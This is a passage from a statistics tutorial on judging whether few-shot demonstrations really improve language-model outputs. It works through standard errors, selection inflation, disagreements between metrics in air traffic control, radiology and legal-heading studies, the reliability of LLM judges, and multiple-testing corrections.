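SE = √(0.25² + 0.58²) = 0.63

(This counts the small sampling term twice, which makes little difference here.) The interval is now 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.63, or −0.2 to 2.2, so the gain is no longer significant. Because five sets give only a rough estimate of the variation between sets, a cautious analyst would replace 1.96 with 2.78, the multiplier for five observations, which widens the interval to −0.8 to 2.8.

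Even with a million articles, the standard error would be about 0.58. With 20 sets of examples, the same spread and the original 1,000 articles, it would fall to 0.39, and a gain of 1.0 would be significant.

In this example, the study could estimate the average gain with only a fifth as many few-shot headlines by drawing a new set for each article, as Brown and colleagues usually did. It would then have 1,000 sets, and the ordinary paired standard error, about 0.32, would already include their variation. But this design doesn't show how much results differ between sets, which matters to a user who will pick one set and keep it.

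### Studies that varied the demonstrations

*TraceLLM* (2026), a classification study about linking software requirements, tested five random sets of examples and ran each one five times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the set from sampling noise. Performance varied by 0.03 to 0.08. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) used five random seeds, but each seed drew both new demonstrations and 200 new test items, so the spread between seeds combines the effects of both.

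In *LUXINSTRUCT*, Philippy, Bernardy and colleagues (2025) varied the demonstrations in open-ended generation. They gave two Gemma 3 models 50 instructions to answer in Luxembourgish, a language with about 400,000 speakers. They ran each few-shot condition with five sets of demonstrations at temperature 1.0, and three LLM judges rated the answers. These are the average clarity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for demonstrations with instructions in Luxembourgish.

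| Model | Zero-shot | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.1 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.9 | 77.6 | 78.9 |

The paper reports only averages over the five sets, not the spread between them, but we can calculate how small the spread would have to be for each gain to be significant. With five sets, a 95% interval extends 2.78 / √5 = 1.24 standard deviations on each side, even if we ignore all other variation. The 12B model's gain of 1.5 points from four demonstrations would be significant only if the standard deviation between sets were below 1.2 points. For the 27B model's gain of 8.7 points, the standard deviation would have to be below 7.0 points. The larger gain is probably real, but the smaller one could easily come from the choice of sets.

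Testing on only 50 instructions adds more uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are inadequate with fewer than a few hundred test items.

The judges didn't agree about the smaller gain either. For the 12B model with four demonstrations, clarity rose by 3.1 points according to DeepSeek-V3 and 2.2 according to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but fell by 0.8 according to GPT-5 mini. Two human annotators largely agreed with the judges, but Philippy and colleagues showed them only pairs of answers on which all three judges had the same preference, so their agreement isn't evidence for which judge to believe when the judges differ.

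The study's comparison of instruction languages is better controlled, because it used the same five sets for every language. Writing the demonstrations' instructions in English instead of Luxembourgish raised all four ratings for both models.

Raut, Zhu and Pacheco (2025), in *Can LLMs Interpret and Leverage Structured Linguistic Representations?*, also used five sets. In one task, models turned a meaning graph, a diagram of who does what to whom, back into the original sentence. Three demonstrations raised the similarity of Llama 3.1 8B's sentences to the originals from 73 to 80 out of 100, but Phi-3's only from 74 to 75. This was the only task in the study without confidence intervals.

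For dialogue summaries, Raut and colleagues calculated 90% intervals from the five sets. Three demonstrations raised similarity to the human summary from 66 to 78 for Llama, from 76 to 80 for Mistral and from 71 to 72 for Phi-3. Phi-3's gain would be significant at that level only if the standard deviation between sets were below about 1 point. Llama's gain could be significant with a much larger standard deviation, but part of it may come from formatting. The researchers cut every response at the first line break, so a zero-shot summary that began with an introductory line would have lost its content.

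Adding the meaning graph to Llama's three-shot prompt raised the average from 78 to 79, and the intervals overlapped. Raut and colleagues count the higher average as part of "strong evidence" that the graphs help. If both prompts used the same sets, comparing their results set by set would be a better test.

### Standard errors that leave something out

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) says that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, citing *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The April 2026 version of Messing's paper gives 57% for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 43% for judging whether answers are safe. The correct standard errors would therefore be about 2.3 and 1.8 times as large as the usual ones.

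These numbers can't be applied directly to few-shot studies. Messing varied factors such as the prompt's wording, the temperature and the judge, but not the demonstrations. In the safety test, 44% of the variance came from judges disagreeing about particular answers and less than 5% from the wording. The proportions could be very different in a study of headlines.

Messing's method does carry over. It uses a small pilot that varies every factor to estimate the variance from each and calculate which additional draws would reduce the standard error most. For the safety test, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five wordings and eight repeated runs, would cut it by only another 3% at much greater cost.

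Messing also shows that collecting more items can make a confidence interval more misleading. Messing took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models, and had three LLM judges score each pair with five wordings of the prompt. With 100 comparisons, a 95% interval based on one judge and one wording contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often. With 2,000 comparisons it did so only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

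### When the model is the unit

To find out whether examples help a single model, its user needs to sample items and sets of examples. A claim that examples help language models in general also needs a sample of models. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (Arcan, 2026) shows how much the choice of model can matter. Three models translated 1,012 English sentences at temperature 0, with no examples and with five. The table gives average chrF++ scores over French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Romanian.

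| Model | Zero-shot score | Gain, random examples | Gain, similar words | Gain, similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Mistral | 51.5 | +3.9 | +4.2 | +4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 56.2 | +0.7 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

How the examples were chosen changed the gain by at most 0.4 points, while the choice of model changed it by almost 5. With random examples, the average gain over the three models is 1.3. If we treat the models as a random sample, the standard deviation of their gains is 2.4 and the standard error is 2.4 / √3 = 1.4. With only three observations, the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from about −4.5 to 7.2. Translating more sentences with the same three models would hardly narrow this interval.

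Mistral's gain may also be largely due to format. Its zero-shot BLEU score for French was 26.8 with the ordinary prompt, and five random examples raised it to 37.2. But when Arcan asked for all five languages at once in JSON, a structured data format, Mistral reached the same score without any examples.

The models tested are never a random sample, because researchers pick the ones they can run. Several sizes from one developer often share training data and methods, so four such models provide less evidence than four unrelated ones.

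A mixed-effects model handles all these sources in a single analysis. The researcher makes a table with one row per gain, labelled with its item, demonstration set and model, and fits an equation:

gain = μ + item + set + model + (set × model) + residual

The average gain μ is a fixed effect, meaning a single unknown number that the analysis estimates. The item, set and model terms are random effects. The software treats each as a draw from a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width. The standard error of μ then accounts for the variation from each source and the number of draws from it. The set × model term allows a set to suit one model better than another. Similarly, *OptiSeq* found that the same order of examples could work well for a Llama model and badly for IBM's Granite.

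The method requires a score for each item, so it doesn't work with BLEU scores computed over a whole test set. Three models are also too few to estimate the variation between models well. With so few, it is better to treat the models as fixed, report each one's gain and limit the claim to those models.

### Choosing the best prompt on the test data

Many papers try several numbers of demonstrations, or several sets, and report the one with the highest test score. This inflates the gain even if none of the prompts is any better than zero-shot. Messing gives the formula for the expected inflation when someone tries K versions and reports the best:

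inflation = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each version's score. The first factor is the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

On the Bengali headlines, Llama's few-shot BERTScores had a standard deviation of 0.068 over 505 articles, so their average has a standard error of 0.068 / √505 = 0.003. Suppose a researcher tried four values of k with five sets of examples each, all 20 prompts were as good as zero-shot, and their errors were independent. The best prompt would still appear to beat zero-shot by about 1.87 × 0.003 = 0.0057, close to Llama's reported gain of 0.0056. Errors on the same articles are usually somewhat correlated, which would make this inflation smaller.

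Only part of a winning set's lead is luck. In the invented example, set A would probably keep most of its 2.6-point gain on new articles, because its interval over articles is narrow. But set A was the best of five sets, so the fair comparison is with the best of five zero-shot instructions. Its gain is also a poor guide to what a user could expect from a randomly drawn set.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on separate development data and then run it once on the test data. Agrawal and colleagues did this with their 100 one-example prompts. The chosen prompt scored an average of 27.8 BLEU on the test data, nearly as high as 16 random examples (28.0). Searching 1,000 examples instead of 100 raised the best score by only 0.5 BLEU.

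Li and colleagues used the same approach for the order of examples and found that about 250 development questions were enough. But the best order for school maths problems did no better than an average order on competition problems, and vice versa.

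## When an improvement appears on one metric and not on another

Even when a gain on one metric holds up on new test items and with other examples, another metric may show a smaller gain or none. The metrics differed in this way in an experiment on air traffic control, where a reply can sound professional and still give a pilot the wrong instruction.

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models act as the controller for a small plane touring San Francisco Bay. They transcribed 36 exchanges from a real flight and gave each model the pilot's calls one at a time. They wrote five prompts, from a few lines about the role to a long list of rules, and ran each with and without a demonstration, the full 49-exchange transcript of a different flight. They also varied whether the dialogue history contained the model's own earlier replies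 or the real controller's. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 540 conversations (9 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 3).

| Score | Average change with the demonstration | Models that improved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | +0.016 | 8 of 9 | 0.008 |
| Normalised BLEU (0 to 1) | +0.009 | 8 of 9 | 0.008 |
| LLM judge, overall rating (1 to 5) | +0.036 | 5 of 9 | 0.55 |

Normalised BLEU is BLEU computed after a program has turned spoken numbers into digits. The judge, GPT-5.5, rated replies on seven criteria, including phraseology, correctness and overall quality. It received the real controller's reply as one correct example and a note that other wordings could also be valid.

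Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that the demonstration made replies look more human "without making them more operationally correct". They may well be right, but they tested significance for the judge's overall rating and not for its correctness rating.

Two of the five prompts already contained sample replies, so they were not zero-shot baselines. The demonstration raised ROUGE-L by an average of 0.024 with the three prompts that had none, but by only 0.006 with the other two.

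### The ROUGE-L test, worked through

The p-value of 0.008 comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test with one gain per model. Each gain is the difference between the model's ROUGE-L with and without the demonstration, after averaging the scores the paper reports for the two kinds of dialogue history.

| Model | Without | With | Change | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1360 | 0.1330 | −0.0030 | 1 |
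| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2015 | 0.2050 | +0.0035 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2410 | 0.2510 | +0.0100 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2060 | 0.2230 | +0.0170 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1870 | 0.2055 | +0.0185 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.2415 | 0.2600 | +0.0185 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.2140 | 0.2370 | +0.0230 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2030 | 0.2320 | +0.0290 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2610 | 0.2925 | +0.0315 | 9 |

The test statistic W is the sum of the ranks of the losses. Only Mixtral lost, and its change is the smallest, so W = 1. (Mixtral and Qwen2.5 14B are so close that rounding could have swapped them, but the paper also reports W = 1.)

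Nine changes can have 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs. In two of them, the ranks of the losses add up to 1 or less, because there are no losses or the only loss is at rank 1. Another two are equally extreme in the other direction, so the p-value is 4/512 = 0.0078.

With nine models, the smallest possible p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004, however large the gains are. The reported statistics for the judge are consistent with five gains, three losses and one tie, which is close to what chance would produce.

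### What the nine models can't show

The nine models are not a random sample, and three of them are Qwen2.5 in different sizes. All the results come from one test flight and one demonstration transcript.

The two metrics also covered different replies. Each combination of model, prompt, demonstration and history produced up to 108 replies (36 exchanges in three runs), and ROUGE-L covered every reply that the researchers scored. To save money, they gave the judge only the 25 replies that most resembled the real controller's. If the demonstration mainly repaired bad replies, the judge's scores were unlikely to reflect the improvement. This selection could explain part of the disagreement, but the published figures don't show how much.

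### Significant on one metric, not significant on the other

The p-values of 0.008 and 0.55 don't prove that the demonstration changed the wording but not the quality. Gelman and Stern (2006) explain why in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*. Suppose one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the two effects is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14, so it could easily be noise.

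The problem also arises when p-values are far apart. Gelman (2019), in *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which most researchers would call strong evidence and no evidence. If they came from two identical experiments, the results would be only 1.1 standard errors apart. The same arithmetic for 0.008 and 0.55 gives about 1.5 standard errors, which is also not significant.

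To find out whether two effects differ, a researcher has to test the difference between them. This is easy when both are measured on the same scale. In the Bengali headline study, Gemini's significant gain in BERTScore exceeded Llama's non-significant one by 0.034 (standard error about 0.0056), so the two effects do differ.

ROUGE-L and a judge's rating have different scales, but the air traffic study's results allow a rough conversion. Its three closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, beat the six open ones by 0.059 ROUGE-L and 1.05 judge points, or about 18 judge points per unit of ROUGE-L. If the demonstration improved replies in the way that a better model does, a ROUGE-L gain of 0.016 should have come with a gain of about 0.29 judge points. The judge's rating rose by only 0.036.

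Whether 0.26 is more than noise depends on how much the shortfall varies between models. The ROUGE-L gains in the table have a standard deviation of 0.0113, or 0.20 judge points at this exchange rate. The paper doesn't print the judge's gain for each model, but its effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the two kinds of gain are unrelated across models, the standard error of the shortfall is:

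SE = √(0.20² + 0.14²) / √9 ≈ 0.08

The 95% interval, using a multiplier of 2.31 for nine observations, runs from about 0.07 to 0.45. It would include zero only if models that gained more on ROUGE-L almost always gained less in the judge's ratings. The study therefore contains evidence that the demonstration improved resemblance to the reference texts more than it improved quality, although the conversion between the two scales is crude and the judge rated only selected replies.

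A researcher with the raw data could test directly whether the gains on the two metrics differ, by putting both metrics on a common scale and running a paired bootstrap on the difference between the gains. The bootstrap would resample whole items, so that each item's four scores (two prompts, two metrics) stay together.

The 0.036-point gain in the judge's score has a 90% interval of about −0.05 to 0.13, so an equivalence test would pass with a margin of 0.2 points but fail with a margin of 0.1.

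### Why a metric can rank models well and prompts badly

ROUGE-L ranked the nine models in almost the same order as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (identical orders would give 1). On single replies, ROUGE-L's correlation was only about 0.5 with the judge and was 0.34 with a human expert's ratings.

The high figure reflects how much the models differ. Their average ratings from the judge ranged from 1.45 for Mixtral to 3.13 for GPT-5.4. A more capable model uses better radio phraseology and gives more correct instructions, so a metric that rewards phraseology will usually rank it higher, even if the metric hardly responds to correctness. But a demonstration can improve a model's phraseology without improving its grasp of the situation, and the metric then no longer measures quality well.

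ROUGE-L also ranks models unreliably when their scores are close. The three closed models are within about 0.03 of each other, and GPT-5.4 has the lowest ROUGE-L of the three but the highest rating from the judge. The demonstration raised ROUGE-L by only about half that range. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend ROUGE-L for selecting models, and their data support that use, but not using it to decide whether a demonstration has improved the content of the replies.

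### How demonstrations raise overlap

Because demonstrations usually resemble the references, a model that copies their length, wording and style can gain on overlap metrics without improving the content.

In one reply in the air traffic study, Gemma 2 9B almost certainly copied an instruction from the demonstration transcript that did not fit the situation. Near the end of the flight, the pilot announced a full-stop landing while still in the air, and the real controller answered with 20 words about the plane ahead. Gemma wrote "Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu", which tells an airborne plane to drive to the place where pilots test their engines before take-off. The last six words are identical to the end of the first controller reply in the transcript. The judge gave Gemma's reply 1 out of 5 and the human expert 2.

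Its ROUGE-L score is nevertheless well above the average for any of the nine models. Six words occur in both texts in the same order (*Cessna*, *715*, *Mike*, *Tango*, *to*, *the*), and the reply has 11 words if "run-up" counts as two:

ROUGE-L = 2 × 6 / (20 + 11) = 0.39

At the same point, GPT-5.4 mini wrote "Cessna 715 Mike Tango runway 31 cleared to land", and both the judge and the expert rated it 5. Five of its nine words match, so by the same formula it scores 2 × 5 / (20 + 9) = 0.34, lower than the dangerous reply's score.

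Replacing a model's own earlier replies with the real controller's had a similar effect. As the conversation went on, correct exchanges accumulated in the prompt, much like extra demonstrations. BLEU-1, which counts only single words, rose for all nine models, by 0.044 on average (p = 0.004). The judge's overall rating fell by 0.078, which is not significant (p = 0.37), and its average rating for not inventing information fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Real controllers mention winds and air pressure, and Ghazanfari and colleagues found that the models began to mention them too, with made-up values.

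*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) gives some evidence on style without relying on individual references, by measuring the statistical distance between collections of human-written and machine-written text. Demonstrations sometimes brought the machine text closer to the human text, but usually only slightly. The distance shrank drastically for Llama 8B on news summaries and short stories, where its zero-shot text was unusually far from the human text. On spoken conversation, one demonstration brought the same model's text closer to the human text than two or three did.

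Overlap metrics can also disagree with one another. In *Towards AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick wrote introductions for research papers. Three demonstrations raised ROUGE-2, which measures overlap in word pairs, from 0.151 to 0.165, but raised BLEU only from 0.1198 to 0.1204. A shorter instruction with no demonstrations raised BLEU to 0.1345. The choice between adding demonstrations and shortening the instruction would therefore depend on the metric used.

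### Radiology reports: style improved most

Radiologists end a report with an "impression", a short conclusion drawn from their findings. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The current status of large language models in summarizing radiology report impressions*, had eight models write impressions for Chinese reports on lung cancer patients. There were 100 reports each from CT, ultrasound and PET-CT scans, and the prompts included zero, one or three example reports. The models, which included early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, are long outdated, but few studies have such detailed human ratings.

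Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist rated the output of the four commercial models from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. "Verisimilitude" meant resemblance to the radiologist's own impression in readability, grammar and style, and "replaceability" meant whether the output could replace that impression. The table shows the average change from prompts with no examples to prompts with three. The PET-CT column omits Baidu's ERNIE Bot because the longer prompts exceeded its input limit.

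| Score | CT | Ultrasound | PET-CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (0 to 1) | +0.16 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| Conciseness (1 to 5) | +1.70 | +1.64 | +0.47 |
| Verisimilitude (1 to 5) | +1.13 | +1.06 | +0.43 |
| Replaceability (1 to 5) | +0.72 | +0.89 | +0.21 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | +0.19 | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

The examples mainly made the impressions shorter and more like a radiologist's. The researchers had removed everything except the impression before the clinicians saw it, so chatty introductions can't explain the difference. Completeness fell slightly, as one might expect of shorter texts.

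Hu and colleagues write that examples may lower correctness and completeness, though usually not significantly. For correctness, this is true only of the PET-CT reports, where two of the three models got slightly worse. Correctness rose for all four models on both CT and ultrasound reports. These gains are small compared with those in style, but chance alone is unlikely to make all eight scores rise. The researchers also used the Mann–Whitney test, which doesn't account for both prompts summarising the same reports. Some of these gains might have been significant in a paired test.

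ROUGE-L is probably the safest of the study's automatic scores. Without examples, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen has a BLEU-1 of 0.000 on ultrasound reports but a ROUGE-L of 0.142. The clinicians found its output very redundant, but redundancy should only lower BLEU's precision, not bring it to zero. A score that low would make sense if the scoring program had swapped the output and the reference, because BLEU's brevity penalty would then have lowered the scores of long outputs. If so, the BLEU gains in this study mostly measure how much the examples shortened the text.

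### Legal headings: a collapse that one metric missed

In the air traffic study, the overlap metrics favoured demonstrations more than the judge did. A study of legal writing found a sharper disagreement between metrics, in which ROUGE and the judge agreed with each other. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) gave models sections of US Supreme Court briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to the court, and asked them to write a heading that captured each section's argument. The few-shot prompt added three example sections with their headings, and o3-mini was the judge.

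Demonstrations lowered the judge's rating for nine of the ten models, by 39% on average. GPT-4o's rating rose from 4.2 to 4.3. For the nine models, scores on SummaC, a metric that estimates whether the source text supports a summary, suggested an improvement instead. The table gives averages over these models and the scores for a sentence copied at random from the section.

| Score | Nine models, zero-shot | Nine models, few-shot | Random sentence |
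|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| ROUGE-1 (0 to 100) | 33.3 | 23.4 | 17.7 |
| SummaC, by sentence (0 to 100) | 31.5 | 37.3 | 90.1 |

The scores for a copied sentence, in the last column, may explain this. A sentence copied from the section gets 90.1 on SummaC because the section supports it, but it makes a poor heading. With demonstrations, the nine models moved towards the copied sentence on all three scores, probably because they had begun to copy or continue the text of the brief instead of writing headings. The four Qwen models averaged about 50 tokens per few-shot heading, the limit Woo and colleagues give for headings, so many of these headings probably broke off mid-sentence.

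Perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model, also improved for five of the nine models. Researchers often treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but a fragment copied from a well-written brief can be fluent too.

In a second task, the models had to supply a heading missing from a table of contents. The effect of demonstrations on the judge's rating varied widely. At the extremes, the rating rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for Llama 3.1 8B and fell from 2.8 to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, sometimes fell when the judge's rating did not. For Qwen2.5 72B, ROUGE-1 fell from 31.3 to 29.1 while the rating rose from 4.0 to 4.3. For GPT-4o, ROUGE-1 fell from 29.3 to 25.5 while the rating stayed at 4.3. Many different headings can fit the same gap, so a model can easily write a suitable one that shares few words with the lawyer's.

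### How reliable the judges are

When a judge and an overlap metric disagree, the judge may be wrong. Woo and colleagues found pairs of headings that differed only in capital letters or a full stop but received different ratings. In one pair, GPT-4o's zero-shot heading got 5 and its few-shot heading got 4, though the only differences were a capital letter at the start and a full stop at the end of the few-shot version. They also found two headings with exactly the same words that got 4 and 5.

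Random errors of one point matter little in an average over many headings, but a consistent preference for a capitalisation style that the demonstrations teach would shift the average. Such a preference could explain GPT-4o's gain of 0.1, but the fall from 4.1 to 2.5 is too large for that. A lawyer on the research team who read a sample of headings could hardly tell those rated 4 from those rated 5, but found both clearly better than those rated 3 or below.

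Woo and colleagues also asked outside experts to rate ten headings, but the experts disagreed widely, and the researchers suspected that some had used AI tools. A member of the team then graded how fair each rating was, without being told who had given it. The judge's ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5 for fairness, while the averages for individual experts ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. This supports the judge somewhat, but the evidence comes from one person's grading and only ten headings.

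In the air traffic study, the judge's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.67 with those of a human expert on 180 replies. The true agreement is probably lower, because the expert could see the judge's scores while rating. The expert's ratings were 0.79 points higher on average. The gap was 0.40 points for replies that the judge rated 4 or 5, and 1.44 points for those it rated 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues take this to mean that the judge is harsh towards bad replies. Some of the difference between the two gaps is unavoidable, though, because they grouped the replies by the judge's ratings, and replies with an extreme score from one rater usually get less extreme scores from another.

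A constant difference in strictness between the judge and the expert doesn't affect a comparison of two prompts, because it cancels out when one prompt's score is subtracted from the other's. The expert is also not always more reliable than the judge. One Gemma 2 9B reply to the pilot included runway traffic that nobody had mentioned. The judge gave the reply 1 out of 5, but the expert gave it full marks on every criterion, including freedom from invented facts.

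A judge can also be good at rating human writing but useless for comparing prompts. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the overall quality of replies. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.63 for replies written by people, but at −0.001 for replies written by a language model. The second figure is the relevant one because a model writes both few-shot and zero-shot outputs. Putting six randomly chosen examples in the judge's prompt raised that figure to 0.66. Researchers therefore need to check a judge on the kind of text it will rate, with the prompt it will use.

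Judges may disagree on whether human writing is better. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) compares three judges on retold stories. Gemini gave the human-written stories the highest scores. Selene and Prometheus, two models built for evaluation, ranked them first only for narrativity, one of several criteria. If demonstrations make a model's stories more like human ones, Gemini's scores might improve while the other two judges' scores do not.

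### When resemblance is the goal

Sometimes a gain in resemblance is what the user wants. Air traffic controllers use prescribed phrases to avoid misunderstandings, so a model that starts using those phrases has made a useful improvement, even if it still needs to give better instructions. Similarly, in the radiology ratings, the clinicians thought that the few-shot impressions came closer to being able to replace a radiologist's, mostly without large gains in correctness. Busy doctors have good reason to prefer a short impression in the usual style to a long one with the same content.

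Quaremba and colleagues wanted realistic machine-written text, so higher overlap was also a real improvement for them. They suggest that factual accuracy stayed level because developers already train models heavily on summarisation. If so, demonstrations had little room to improve accuracy.

The argument is weaker when the references aren't very good. Before Woo and colleagues removed the weakest headings from their data, the judge gave the lawyers' headings an average of 3.4, against 4.2 for GPT-4o without demonstrations. By that judge's standard, a model that wrote more like the lawyers would get a higher ROUGE score but produce worse headings. The judge may be undervaluing what experienced lawyers do, and only other lawyers or judges in court could settle that. A law firm that wants all its briefs to sound alike would still have reason to prefer headings that overlap more with the lawyers'.

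## Testing many metrics, languages and prompts at once

Because metrics can disagree, researchers often report several of them, usually in several languages and with several numbers of demonstrations. Every addition gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result. Three metrics, five languages and three shot counts, each compared with zero-shot, make 45 tests. If demonstrations had no effect at all, 45 × 0.05 = 2.25 of them would still be significant on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

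1 − 0.95^45 = 0.90

A paper with two significant differences among its 45 comparisons has therefore found about as many as chance alone would produce.

In practice, the tests in such a grid are correlated, because the metrics all score the same outputs and every shot count is compared with the same zero-shot outputs. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false positives, which stays at 2.25, but it makes them come in groups. If the three metrics always agreed, the grid would effectively contain only 15 tests, and the chance of any false positive would be 54%. If the three shot counts also always agreed, it would effectively contain five tests, and the chance would be 23%. For a real grid, the chance lies between 23% and 90%.

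The grouping also makes false positives look more convincing. A gain that is significant on BLEU, chrF and ROUGE-L may come from one lucky set of outputs scored three times.

### Three claims and the rule for each

A researcher has to be stricter for some claims than for others. The table contains invented p-values for a study with three metrics and five languages. Each is one-sided, so it is the probability of a gain at least as large as the one observed if demonstrations didn't help.

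| Language | chrF | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.350 |
| Swahili | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.060 |
| Hindi | 0.012 | 0.150 | 0.025 |
| Thai | 0.030 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| German | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.510 |

Suppose the researcher wants to claim that demonstrations improve Tamil text on at least one metric. Testing three metrics gives three chances of a lucky result, so this claim needs a correction. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. For Tamil that gives 3 × 0.001 = 0.003, which supports the claim. The same claim about Thai isn't supported, because the corrected p-value is 3 × 0.018 = 0.054.

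The claim that demonstrations improve text on every metric needs no correction for multiple testing, but all three tests have to pass at 0.05. Thai passes, with a largest p-value of 0.041, and Tamil fails on the judge's scores. If the claim is false, at least one metric has no real gain, and that metric's test has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Adding metrics therefore makes the claim harder to establish, whether it is true or false. If each of three independent tests has 80% power, all three will pass only 51% of the time, though correlation between the metrics raises that figure.

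Oddly, the Thai results pass the test for the stronger claim but fail the test for the weaker one. This happens because the Bonferroni correction uses only the smallest p-value, even though the other two are also low. A researcher who had planned to test for a gain on every metric could make both claims, since that would also be a gain on at least one. Choosing whichever test works after seeing the p-values would bring back the original problem.

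Claims about languages usually fall between "at least one" and "every". Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, show how to test whether one system beats another on at least u of N datasets, using what statisticians call a partial-conjunction test. The researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, takes the one in position u and calculates:

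p = (N − u + 1) × (the u-th smallest p-value)

If the claim is false, at most u − 1 languages have a real gain. In the worst case those languages account for the u − 1 smallest p-values, so the test sets these aside. It then applies the Bonferroni correction to the N − u + 1 languages that remain. For the chrF column, the results are:

| Claim | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Better in at least 1 language | 5 × 0.001 | 0.005 |
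| Better in at least 2 | 4 × 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Better in at least 3 | 3 × 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Better in at least 4 | 2 × 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Better in all 5 | 1 × 0.200 | 0.200 |

The researcher works down the table until a claim fails, so the study supports a gain in at least three languages. The chance that this method overstates the number of languages with a gain is at most 5%. Counting the p-values below 0.05 would have given four languages.

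The researcher can also combine the rules to claim that demonstrations improve text on every metric in at least u languages. To do this, they take the largest p-value in each row and run the same test on those five values. The smallest of the five is 0.041, for Thai, and 5 × 0.041 = 0.205, which is above 0.05. So although nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05, the researcher can't make this claim for even one language unless they had chosen Thai beforehand.

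### When the languages are independent

A second version of the partial-conjunction test, based on Fisher's method, combines all the remaining p-values instead of using only the smallest. For the chrF column, it supports a gain in at least four languages (p = 0.037).

It can also find more differences than a simple count of significant results would. Dror and colleagues compared two parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, on seven kinds of English text. One parser was more accurate on all seven, but only two of the p-values were below 0.05, and the others ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. Fisher's version showed that this parser was better on at least five of the seven, because so many fairly low p-values would rarely occur together by chance. A few-shot study with small but consistent gains in many languages could benefit in the same way.

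Fisher's version is valid only if the tests are independent. Dror and colleagues simulated 100 tests with no real differences, about two thirds of them in correlated groups. Fisher's version gave false positives in 23% of the runs, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. They treat datasets as dependent if they share items or if one is a transformation of another. Many multilingual test sets contain the same sentences translated into each language, so they are probably dependent by this definition.

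The p-values also have to be one-sided, and one of the paper's own examples seems to violate this. Dror and colleagues compared two programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on in 23 languages. They list six languages in which one program, MIMICK, does better than the other, but the accuracies they print show MIMICK doing worse in three of the six (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The test was probably two-sided, so large differences in the other program's favor counted as evidence that MIMICK was better.

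### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A partial-conjunction test gives a number of languages, but readers usually want to know which ones. The Holm procedure answers that question:

1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its limit. Every comparison before that point is significant, and the rest are not.

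The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts from the same sorted list but has more generous limits:

1. Compare the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/N.
2. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
3. Count that comparison and all those before it as significant, even if some of the earlier ones were above their own limits.

Here are both sets of limits for the chrF column.

| Language | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
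|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0.001 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| Swahili | 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Hindi | 0.012 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Thai | 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.040 |
| German | 0.200 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

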